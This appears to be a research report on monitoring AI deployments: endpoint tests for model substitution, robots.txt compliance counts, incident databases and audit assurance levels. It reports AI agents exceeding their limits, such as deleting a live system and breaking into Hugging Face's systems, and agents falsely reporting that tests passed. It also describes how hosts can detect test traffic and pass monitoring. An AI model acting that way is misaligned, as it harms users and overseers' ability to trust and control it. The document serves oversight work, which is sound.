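The power figures come from simulated cheating, in which *API-TAIL* mixed real answers from the substitutes with answers the company generated on its own copy of the claimed model. An actual cheating host would also have its own prompts and penalties, which could make the substitute easier or harder to detect. The company classified endpoints as honest from their documentation and a short probe, without inspecting any servers, so the 26 could include a host whose cheating went undetected. However, the company fixed its thresholds and comparisons before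 scoring any of the collected answers, which reduces the risk that it tuned the test to get good results.

For some endpoints outside the plain honest group, whether the test gave the right result depends on the list of permitted configurations. One host documents that it adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged that host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. If rule 1 permits the prompt, the monitor has to add it to the list and recalibrate the test. Endpoints with roughly 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short answers. On long answers, the test flagged five such Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits, though several of them also ignored the requested temperature.

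### Tool choices, obscure facts and random strings

Some deployments that act as agents return only a tool call, so there is no text to score. Wang and colleagues instead test which tool the model picks. They make a neutral request and offer several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. Models have stable preferences among such tools, so the test compares the model's choices with those of a trusted reference. It repeats each of 20 situations 50 times, with the tools in random order.

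This test separated all 630 pairs of different models in a pool of 36. In the system-prompt experiment above, it raised 1 false alarm in 15, compared with 10 for Model Equality Testing. It is much weaker at detecting partial substitution. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o, the test failed to detect the substitution once half the requests went to the genuine model. A host that sent a tenth of its traffic to a substitute model would almost certainly pass.

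Another approach uses facts that a model barely knows. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask a reference model for obscure numbers and keep the questions to which it repeatedly gives the same answer, right or wrong. Repeated mistakes are especially useful because other models are unlikely to share them. On fresh queries, four reference models matched their own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. The monitor counts the mismatches at a suspect endpoint and flags it if there are more than the reference model's own inconsistency can plausibly explain. Since the reference can be the developer's official service, the method also works for models whose weights are secret.

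Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions in which the claimed model was replaced by one in the same or a cheaper price class. They had no false alarms in 44 comparisons of a model with itself (16 in the original experiment and 28 in September 2026). By the arithmetic used for refusals, zero in 44 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

They also tested 28 real endpoints on six platforms that resell access to models, and flagged 7. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. At the most extreme one, 48% of answers differed from the reference for Claude Opus 4.6, whose own answers differed from each other only 4% of the time. Two others were close to the decision threshold. A flag shows that an endpoint's answers don't match the reference, but the cause could be a substitute model, an altered configuration or something else. Substitution is more plausible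 because cheaper versions were flagged more often. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* introduces IRIS, a test that asks a model for random digits or coin flips. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own biases. The test also estimates what share of traffic a host diverts. This estimate was 0.04 when the researchers changed only the temperature and 0.53 when they swapped the underlying model. They designed the test to ignore temperature changes, reasoning that a host billing by the token gains nothing from them.

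The same paper shows how the number of requests a monitor needs depends on the share diverted. Suppose the host diverts a share ε of requests to a substitute model, which with probability q gives an answer that the genuine model would almost never give. In m requests, the monitor sees at least one such answer with probability at least 1 − (1 − εq)ᵐ, which is the formula for refusals with p = εq. If ε = 10% and q = 50%, about 60 requests give a 95% chance of seeing one. If the two models' answers overlap so much that no single answer identifies the substitute, the number of requests needed grows with 1/ε², so halving the diverted share quadruples it.

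These tests are hard to rank because each paper reports that its own method performs best. In Fang and colleagues' trials, Model Equality Testing flagged 29 of 30 honest set-ups. In *API-TAIL*, an adapted version had almost no false alarms but no power to detect 10% substitution. These results are compatible because Fang and colleagues compared endpoints with a single reference, while *API-TAIL* widened the threshold to cover every permitted configuration. IRIS had a false-alarm rate of 1.7% in its own paper's main experiment, but it wrongly flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints when Fang and colleagues ran it. A monitor that plans to publish accusations should measure false alarms itself, on endpoints whose configuration it controls.

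### A developer tests its hosts

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, tests for faulty service rather than for substitution in particular. After users reported odd benchmark scores, the company found that many cases came from wrong sampling settings, and that differences between its own service and other hosts were widespread. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the resulting tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. It has six checks:

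- A preliminary check establishes whether the host enforces the required settings, such as temperature. A host has to pass it before the others begin.
- OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all.
- MMMU Pro covers more varied images and reveals faults in how the host prepares them.
- AIME2025, a set of competition maths problems with very long answers, reveals memory faults and losses from low precision that short tests miss.
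- A tool-call check compares when the host's copy calls a tool with when Moonshot's service does.
- SWE-Bench has the model complete full coding tasks as an agent.

For comparison, Moonshot publishes its own service's scores on three of these: 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME2025 and 78.8 on the image part of MMMU Pro. A full run took about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers, or roughly 240 processor-hours.

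The tool-call check replays stored conversations. One version, documented in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, uses 2,000 published prompts, each with the official service's decision on whether to call a tool. The host receives an F1 score, which combines the share of its tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that it reproduced. The pass mark is roughly 0.73. The repaired vLLM installation scored about 0.84, although 24% of its tool calls still had invalid contents.

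Moonshot has published results for named hosts. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, an automated summary of the project, gives early similarity scores on 4,000 requests, ranging from 99.26% for Moonshot's own Turbo service to 48.93% for the host AtlasCloud. Moonshot has also promised to maintain a public leaderboard, reasoning that publicity will encourage hosts to improve accuracy.

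A low score shows customers that something is wrong with a host's service, but not what. The vLLM case shows that a host can fail badly while running the right weights, and a host running a cheaper model might pass if that model handles tools well.

The official service is also an imperfect standard for comparison. According to vLLM, the service corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before they reach the model and prevents the model from calling tools that weren't included in the request. A host that runs the published weights without this software will score lower, even though it serves the model that Moonshot released.

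Moonshot also competes with the hosts it judges. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the tool as a way to choose among providers, and also promotes the company's own service as much better at tool calls. The scores could still be accurate, and the company cites an outside evaluation that agrees with them. Most of the tool is open source, so others can repeat those measurements, but Moonshot hasn't released the SWE-Bench part. Moonshot also chose the tasks and the pass mark, and it uses its own service's answers as the correct ones in the tool-call check. An outside monitor could reuse the code and set its own pass mark.

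### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good test produces mostly false accusations if violations are rare. Suppose a monitor tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 20 violate rule 1, with a power of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. It flags 18 of the 20 violators and 49 of the 980 compliant endpoints. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct.

The monitor can retest the 67 flagged endpoints. If the second test is independent of the first, it flags about 16 of the 18 violators and 2 or 3 of the 49 compliant endpoints, so about 87% of the endpoints flagged twice are violators. Requiring two flags reduces power from 0.9 to 0.81, so the monitor misses about four violators instead of two.

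It is a strong assumption that the errors of the two tests are independent. Fresh requests will probably clear a host if the first false alarm was bad luck in the sampling, but the same test will flag it again if the cause was a permitted but unlisted system prompt, as happened in 99% of audits for the endpoint described earlier. Suppose 40 of the 49 false alarms have a lasting cause like this. About 16 violators and 40 compliant hosts then remain flagged after the retest, so only 29% of the flags are correct, barely more than before.

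The second test should therefore use different evidence. A monitor that flagged a host based on its text could retest it using tool choices, which system prompts affect much less. In Wang and colleagues' version, however, this works only if the host diverts a large share of its traffic. The monitor could also ask the host for its settings, add them to the permitted configurations if the rule allows them, and rerun the text test.

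### When an operator recognises the test

An operator that recognises test traffic can treat it differently, for instance by sending it to the genuine model. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ still holds, but p is then the failure rate on the monitor's requests, which may be far lower than the rate for other customers. Published prompts such as those in the tool-call check are the easiest to recognise.

A monitor can make this harder by sampling without notice and using requests that look like those of ordinary users. *API-TAIL* uses real user conversations, code and maths as prompts, and needs only one answer to each. Fang and colleagues' method can generate new factual questions cheaply, and rewording them or sending them one at a time didn't weaken detection in their experiments. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private. They trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool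 choices. It passed the test in situations used in training but failed in new ones.

Ordinary-looking requests don't help much with rule 2, because a request for forbidden material stands out however it is worded. A host may also suspend an account that sends 300 such requests, which would be sensible protection against abuse but would end the test early. The monitor could agree in advance that the host will leave its account open, but then the host would know which account to watch.

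Private questions also become less useful with use, because the host can store every question the monitor sends. And a host may treat customers differently depending on their account, the time of day or how busy its servers are. A monitor can spread its requests over several accounts and weeks, within the host's terms of service, which will catch a host that cheats all customers alike. If the host cheats only one large client, the monitor's accounts will keep getting the genuine model. To establish which weights answered that client's requests, the monitor would need evidence from inside the system, such as a cryptographic proof of the computation.

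## Reading traffic logs, user reports and incident records

A monitor that sends test requests learns only how a deployment treats the monitor. Records kept by other people can show how it treats its users, the websites its agents visit and the people it harms. Web servers log visits, users save and share conversations, and people who are harmed complain to journalists or public databases. An outsider can often collect this evidence without the operator's help. But it is not a random sample, so a count of complaints or violations can be a poor guide to how often a deployment misbehaves.

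Researchers and companies have focused much of their counting on robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that bots should not fetch. The owner can address all bots or name particular ones. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022, but, as *terms.txt* (2026) points out, nothing on the server enforces it, so a bot that ignores the file still gets the page.

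### How a server log becomes a violation count

Suppose the twelve hosts in the earlier example add a fifth rule, that their agents will obey robots.txt. A website can check the rule from its own log:

1. For each request, the server records the time, the sender's internet address, the page and the user agent (the visitor's name for itself).
2. The monitor picks out the AI bots by comparing the user agents with a list of known names, such as ChatGPT-User or ClaudeBot.
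3. It finds the version of robots.txt that was in force at the time and checks whether that version barred this bot from this page.
4. It divides the number of barred requests by the number of all requests from the bots it identified.

Step 3 needs to allow for some delay, because OpenAI's search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to a changed file, according to PPC Land's account of the company's documentation.

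Step 2 causes most of the trouble, because the name may be false. Suppose a log shows 1,000 requests under one bot's name, 100 of them to barred pages, for a violation rate of 10%. If an impostor sent 60 of those 100, the real bot's rate is 40 in 940, or about 4%. If there was no impostor, but the bot's operator also sent 400 requests to barred pages under an ordinary browser's name, the rate is 500 in 1,400, or about 36%. The entries under the bot's name look the same in both cases.

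Internet addresses help to expose impostors. When the bot-monitoring company TollBit tested several chatbots for its *State of the Bots* (2025), ChatGPT's visits came from addresses on a list that OpenAI publishes. Anthropic published no such list, so TollBit could trace Claude's visits only to Google's cloud, which many other companies rent. TollBit also found about 45 million requests from a user agent called "Google" and confirmed the owner by looking up the addresses' domain. Google's documentation did not mention this user agent, so a monitor relying on the documented names would have missed these requests. The signed requests described earlier would also expose impostors, but not an operator that disguises its own bot.

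A log shows what a bot took but not what the operator did with it, which matters to the many site owners who accept search engines but refuse AI training. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web, reports that over a third of the crawler activity it sees comes from bots that collect pages for both purposes. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, gives the company's account of the problem. Logs also don't show how often an operator reuses a page. TollBit put up a page displaying a code that changed every second and asked chatbots to read it. ChatGPT gave different accounts the same old code for about 30 minutes after each fetch, so one log entry could represent many answers.

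### What TollBit's percentages measure

The trade press has widely covered TollBit's violation counts. The late 2025 figure comes from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, and the 2026 figure comes from Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

| Period | Share that reached barred pages | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% | Requests by AI bots to sites in TollBit's network |
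| April to June 2025 | 13.26% | The same |
| October to December 2025 | About 30% | The same, as Digiday describes it |
| January to June 2026 | About 15% | Identified page-fetching agents on European sites |

The last figure can't be compared with the others, so the drop from 30% to 15% is not evidence that bots became more compliant. It covers only European sites and only page fetchers, the bots that load a page to answer a question someone has asked a chatbot. As Search Engine Journal words it, the figure is also a share of agents, not of requests.

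The earlier rise in TollBit's series is also ambiguous, because site owners were adding bans throughout the period, which could have caused some of it. By June 2025, 73% of the sites in one group that TollBit followed barred GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. If a bot never reads robots.txt and owners bar it from a tenth of the pages it requests, its violation rate is 10%. If they later bar it from three tenths, the rate rises to 30%, even though the bot's behavior hasn't changed.

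The same effect can make a little-known bot look well behaved. PPC Land notes that a bot can't break a rule against it if no site has named it. Only 9% of the European sites barred Claude-User, Anthropic's page fetcher, compared with 26% of the North American ones.

It is fairer to divide by the number of sites that named the bot. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each reached barred pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them. This measure still favours small bots, because one forbidden visit is enough for a site to count and busy bots make more visits.

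TollBit also benefits commercially when publishers conclude that robots.txt doesn't work, because it gives websites free bot analytics and runs a paywall through which they can charge bots for access. That is no reason to think the counts are wrong, but its sample consists of its own customers. The 2026 edition drew on 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, and found that AI bots scraped European sites much more heavily than North American ones. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that Cloudflare and DataDome, which also monitor bot traffic, did not see the same gap in their own data. One researcher suggested that TollBit's mix of customers might explain the gap.

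### Academic measurements

Academic studies have reported better compliance by the large AI companies. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites one in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the web archive Common Crawl followed robots.txt as written. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another that found moderate compliance and attributed some of the violations to spoofing by impostors. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) summarises work by Liu and colleagues, who found that bots comply less with strict instructions than with lenient ones. These results don't necessarily contradict TollBit's, because they mainly concern crawlers that gather pages in bulk. Digiday reports that TollBit's worst offender in late 2025 was instead a page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, which took 42% of its scrapes from sites that had explicitly barred it.

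In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied page fetchers by setting up two websites and asking AI services questions about the pages. They tagged each web address with the service they sent it to, so they could tell which service was behind every request, whatever name the visitor used.

Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt before requesting pages, and 99.9% of its page requests came within an hour of a request for the file. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, never requested it, and neither did any visitor that the researchers could attribute to xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Both test sites gave all bots full access, so no service broke an instruction in this part of the study. Outside its test periods, TollBit saw OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, reading robots.txt, so OpenAI may get the file through another bot. But TollBit's counts suggest that ChatGPT-User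 often doesn't act on the file even if OpenAI has a copy.

xAI's fetcher shows how badly a count by name can go wrong. It presented itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac, sent a median of six requests per question, and used addresses on more than a thousand networks. When Chen and colleagues checked 100 of its requests by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies. A website that counted violations by user agent would not have identified any of these visits as xAI's, however many barred pages they reached.

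### Does a fetch for a user count as crawling?

Even when a bot is correctly identified, companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to pages it fetches at a user's request. OpenAI says in its documentation that because a person's question triggers ChatGPT-User, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Perplexity, an AI search company, takes the same view of its own fetcher. Google added a fetcher called Google-Agent to its documentation in March 2026 and noted that user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it, including the one that fetches pages for users.

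The case for exempting user-requested fetches from robots.txt rests on a comparison with browsers. People don't consult robots.txt when they open a page in a browser, so it seems odd that they should need permission to have software open it for them. Chen and colleagues answer that a browser shows the page to a person, while a fetcher passes it to another program, so robots.txt arguably applies. Their measurements may support a stronger objection. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept pages fetched for one account and used the copies to answer questions from another. It is hard to describe a fetch as one person's visit when it is used to answer many people's questions. An operator that discarded the page after each answer would have a better claim to the exemption.

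TollBit counts every request to a barred page, whether or not the operator has said that its bot complies with robots.txt. If a monitor instead counted only requests that broke the operator's published policy, an operator could improve its record by editing its documentation. PPC Land reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed its statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt. After that date, forbidden visits by ChatGPT-User would drop out of the narrower count even if the bot behaved the same. About 75% of the quarter in which TollBit measured the 42% had passed by then, so many of those visits probably broke the policy OpenAI had published at the time. If a monitor published both counts, readers could see whether an operator had changed its bot's behaviour or only its documentation.

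In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get round sites' instructions. To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had listed and barred all bots from them in robots.txt. It then asked Perplexity about the sites, and the service described their contents. The test was strong because no older copy of the pages existed and no other site had described them, so an accurate answer meant that Perplexity, or someone working for it, had fetched them despite the ban.

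Perplexity replied that fetching a page for a user is not crawling, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's automated browsers for Perplexity's. The first point is a disagreement about what the rule covers, and it is reasonably consistent with the test, since Cloudflare had asked its questions as a user would. The second point matters more for Cloudflare's wider claim about disguised traffic to other websites, which depended on correctly identifying that traffic as Perplexity's. The second point doesn't explain how the service could describe the test pages.

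Attributing disguised traffic remains a research problem. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) proposes a method that combines layers of technical and behavioural fingerprints. Courts have not forced agents to identify themselves. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court set aside a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to identify the agent in its user-agent string (*Get In, Decide, Prove* describes the case briefly).

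### Transcripts that users share

Much of what a deployment does never appears in a website's log, but its users may see it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that searches publicly posted conversations for signs of deception, scheming (covertly pursuing aims nobody gave the system) and similar behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues report that the observatory has documented hundreds of incidents.

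Classifying a transcript takes judgement because it records what a system wrote and did but not why. If a coding agent deletes a folder that the user had told it to keep, it may have disregarded the instruction, misread it, or lost it during a long conversation. Deception is easier to establish when the transcript includes the agent's actions as well as its words. If an agent reports that all tests passed but the log contains no test run, a reviewer can tell that the report is false without knowing the agent's motives, although it could still be an error.

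Bollinger and colleagues studied how open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could help detect AI systems operating outside human control. They assessed twelve kinds of evidence, including the kind the Observatory uses, and rated how feasible each is to collect.

| Feasibility | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| High | Transcripts that users share; work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs; procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings; public code repositories, including leaked access keys; incident databases |
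| Medium | Network traffic to model providers; plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing; vendors' security and supply-chain records; statistical fingerprints of an agent's infrastructure; oddities in a chain of decisions; continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up |
| Low | Unexpected connections, or copying across infrastructure (high for someone with a regulator's access) |

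An outside group without special access could start collecting the five kinds of evidence in the top row. Most are documents or posts that anyone can read. Excessive thoroughness is an exception in practice because an outsider can judge an agent's work only if somebody publishes it. Evidence that is easy to collect may also reveal little. Bollinger and colleagues give a high detection value to only two of the five, shared transcripts and excessive thoroughness.

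Their summary is in places more optimistic than their ratings. It lists three priorities for detection and describes all three as possible with existing open-source methods, but they rate one of these, searching for unexpected connections and copying, low without a regulator's access. They also call traffic to model providers the most reliable point of detection, but acknowledge that cloud companies and model vendors are the ones who can see it.

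Nobody has tested the framework on a confirmed case of loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues explain that none has been confirmed in the real world, and they treat the Observatory's incidents as possible early signs. Nobody has therefore measured the false-alarm rate or statistical power of any of the twelve kinds of evidence. Their praise for the Observatory is also not fully independent, because the study's expert adviser works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

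### How incident databases fill up

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many AI systems, but they find those reports in different ways. The AI Incident Database runs a leaderboard to encourage people to submit more reports. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches news from outlets it considers reputable. The AIAAIC Repository also takes submissions from the public and covers events that have become publicly known.

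Sidhu and colleagues show that the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm, AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm, and the OECD requires that harm has happened. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. If an engineer had stopped the deletion just before it began, the AI Incident Database could have recorded a near miss, but the event would not have met the OECD's definition.

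A database's total can therefore change when its editors adopt a new definition, add news sources or attract keen volunteers. Breakdowns by type are no more reliable, because the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes but nobody has applied any of them to all its records. A chart of one type of failure may mostly reflect which records have been classified.

### When reports double

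The number of reports also depends on how much people use a system. Suppose users of the twelve hosts' assistant hold 10 million conversations in January and send a monitor 200 reports of harmful behaviour. In June they hold 20 million conversations and send 400 reports. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate is 20 per million conversations in both months. There are twice as many bad experiences, which matters to the victims and to whoever answers the complaints, but the assistant is no more likely to misbehave in a given conversation.

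The rate has its own weakness, because it combines how often the assistant fails with how often people report a failure:

reports = conversations × failures per conversation × share of failures reported

If a newspaper story made users twice as likely to report a failure they saw, 20 million conversations would produce 800 reports instead of 400, even if the assistant had not changed. If the developer had also halved the failure rate, the count would stay at 400 and the monitor would miss the improvement.

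The choice of denominator also affects the answer. An agent that used to work for five minutes at a time and now works for an hour has far more opportunities to go wrong in each conversation, so a monitor might prefer to count reports per hour of work or per thousand actions rather than per conversation. Operators know these totals, but outsiders usually have to estimate them. Bot counts also need a denominator. TollBit counted more than 26 million scrapes that bypassed robots.txt in March 2025, a number that would grow with bot traffic even if each bot complied as often as before.

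Small counts also vary by chance. A monitor could easily receive four reports one month and eight the next with no change in use, failures or reporting. If each of 12 reports were equally likely to fall in either month, at least eight would fall in the second about 19% of the time.

### Missing, repeated, false and misdirected reports

Many failures go unreported because nobody notices them. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application, and a user may not check a confident answer. Bollinger and colleagues found that people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, so reports could fall as oversight weakens. Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. The number of missing incidents could be estimated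 by comparing two databases, as with the two lists of hosts, but the estimate would be too low if both draw on the same news stories.

Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. One dramatic transcript may attract dozens of reposts and several news articles, and two databases may each file it under a different headline. A monitor can group reports by date, system and wording, then count each group once. Grouping too broadly would hide recurring faults, though, because different users who encounter the same fault will post similar transcripts. The monitor can record both the number of events and the number of reports, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

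Some transcripts are false. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and a genuine one may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked the assistant to play a villain. The full conversation, with every instruction and tool call, is much better evidence, and a link to a copy on the operator's site is harder to forge than a screenshot. The monitor can also try to reproduce the behaviour, but a failed attempt doesn't prove fraud, because a few hundred tries can easily miss a rare fault.

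A user report can describe a problem accurately but name the wrong organisation. A user of the twelve-host assistant will probably give the assistant's name, which all twelve hosts share. Someone who reached it through a reseller or a marketplace may not know which host answered, and a company's IT department may have added the instruction that caused the problem. Before publishing a host's name, a monitor should ask the user for the exact time, the web address or app, and any request number that appeared with the answer. The host can look up that number in its records and confirm or deny that the conversation took place there, but a monitor without access to those records has to rely on what the host says.

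## Inspecting an operator's records, systems and staff

An inspector who can read an operator's records, question its staff and test its systems can check far more than a customer can. In the twelve-host example, a host's support tickets show when its staff learned of an incident, and its configuration history shows which model it had assigned to a client on a given day.

### Violations that leave no outside trace

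Customers can't tell when a company skips a promised safety test, because the model it sells is the same either way. If engineers fix an incident quietly, nobody else may hear of it. Poor protection of a model's weights looks the same as good protection until somebody steals them. And customers can't send requests to an unreleased model that a developer uses internally to write code or help train other models.

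Sometimes an internal failure reaches outsiders, but they see only part of it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack, but OpenAI held the transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

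A company's own statistics may not reveal dangerous gaps in its monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. But OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which the attack began. An overall percentage doesn't show whether the unmonitored part is harmless or unusually dangerous.

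The table suggests the least information that could establish each kind of violation, assuming the operator's records are genuine.

| Violation | Least information needed | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Serving another model to everyone, or helping with forbidden requests | Public interface | A customer account can be enough, within the error rates of the tests |
| Serving another model to one client | Logs of that client's requests and the configuration history | The monitor's own accounts may get the right model |
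| Switching off a safeguard for a week | Configuration history | Tests before and after would find it working |
| Reporting an incident late or never | Logs or tickets that show when staff learned of it | The recipient knows only when a report arrived |
| Skipping a promised test | Internal documents: dated test records and a list of releases | The released model is the same either way |
| Training a model in a way that rewards concealment, against a promise | Model internals, including versions saved during training | The finished model may no longer show the behaviour |
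| Suppressing a warning from staff | Interviews, with documents where they exist | Perhaps nobody wrote the warning down |
| Misusing AI inside the company | Logs of internal use | Outsiders can't reach the internal systems |
| Failing to contain or monitor internal agents | Live systems | A written policy describes only what should happen |

An inspector who sees only the minimum information may still be left in doubt. For example, if a test record is missing, the company may have skipped the test or lost the file, and the inspector would have to interview the people who were meant to run it to find out which. Charnock and colleagues expect most assessments to combine documents, interviews and direct access to systems, so that evaluators can check each against the others.

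### How much an auditor takes on trust

The organisation under inspection supplies most of this evidence, so readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor could check independently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels are meant for audits of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

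At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The auditor might have to trust, for example, that the company will release the version it supplied for testing and that the documents it handed over are complete.

An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. It could compare a claim about testing with the test records and what staff say. But it would still have to trust that the company hadn't arranged the records and staff's answers to mislead it.

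At AAL-3, the auditor assumes even less, but a determined company might still deceive it. The auditor can rule out deception serious enough to affect its conclusions only at AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally. It matched the best existing practice in January 2026, so companies could adopt it without waiting for new methods. They want audits of the most advanced developers, whose undetected failures could do the most harm, to reach AAL-2 soon. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilots to change this. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and could gain work from these recommendations. But the argument for stating an audit's level doesn't depend on who makes it, because "We found no skipped tests" is a much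 weaker statement when the auditor saw only the tests the company chose to show.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A company and an evaluator could therefore disagree about how deep the access should be while both claiming to follow the code.

### Checking a company against its own safety framework

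Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists frameworks from companies including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether a company follows its framework. Aidan Homewood and colleagues examined such reviews in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues draw on their work.

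A reviewer looking for skipped tests has to start with the releases and list every occasion on which the framework required a test, preferably using a source that the testing team doesn't control, such as deployment logs. Checking only the test reports may reveal mistakes in the tests that took place, but it won't reveal which tests were skipped.

Suppose a company put 40 model versions into internal use in a year and skipped the required test for 4 of them. A reviewer who picks 10 of the 40 at random and asks for dated test records has a 70% chance of including at least one of the 4. Picking 20 raises the chance to about 95%. If the company leaves the 4 untested versions off the list it gives the reviewer, no sample from that list will include them, whatever its size.

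Interviews can reveal omissions from the list, but according to Homewood and colleagues, employees may withhold or alter what they tell reviewers because of psychological concerns, pressure within the organisation or legal worries. Employees may also say more in an informal conversation than through official channels, so reviewers who spend time in the building may have an advantage.

Vague promises are hard to review. Anthropic's framework says the company and outside parties will evaluate its models "as appropriate", and OpenAI's framework promises independent evaluation "when available and feasible". Under such wording, a reviewer may be unable to call it a violation if a company releases a model without outside evaluation. A company can also comply fully with a framework that requires too little. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check regulations and industry best practice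 as well as the company's own policies.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an evaluator can do mainly with documents. For METR's review of a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by AI models, Anthropic supplied existing internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. The materials included an unredacted copy of the report and a draft critique by an Anthropic team. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR asked whether Anthropic had given enough information about each major claim, whether the reasoning held up, and whether METR agreed. A reviewer can find unsupported claims this way without inspecting the systems the report describes, but is much less likely to find a fault that the company hasn't noticed.

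Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that part of the law.

### When an audit result expires

Audit results go out of date, as endpoint test results do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not verify the final configuration. The institute's finding applied to a version that OpenAI no longer planned to release, and no government evaluator had confirmed that the new version was better.

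Audit findings expire sooner when relevant changes are more frequent. Suppose a developer makes a change that affects a particular finding once every 30 days on average, at random times. If an auditor visits every 90 days, the relevant part of the system will stay as the auditor found it for an average of about 32% of the time between visits ((1 − e⁻³)/3). Visiting every 30 days would raise this to about 63%.

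Few changes affect every finding, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when a condition no longer holds. An auditor of one of the twelve hosts might write that its result on forbidden requests holds only for a named set of weights, a dated system prompt and a particular filter. If the host replaced the filter, that result would lapse, but a finding about how staff handle incidents could remain valid.

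The events that should trigger a new review include:

- a new release or a large increase in a model's capabilities;
- more computing power for the model's reasoning, or access to new tools;
- changes to monitoring or to what internal agents may do;
- a serious incident, or evidence that a safeguard has failed.

Most of these events are visible only inside the company, so a monitor depends on the company to report them, and the company may in good faith consider a change too small to count. Scheduled visits catch some of the events that go unreported. Surprise visits make it harder for the company to prepare a flattering picture, though Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they are difficult to arrange when evaluators need vetting and special equipment. They prefer a continuous presence with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Brundage and colleagues would use periodic reviews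 for things that change slowly, such as governance, and automated checks for things that change quickly, such as a model's public behaviour.

### METR at Anthropic, March 2026

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators receive employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's monitoring of its own AI agents.

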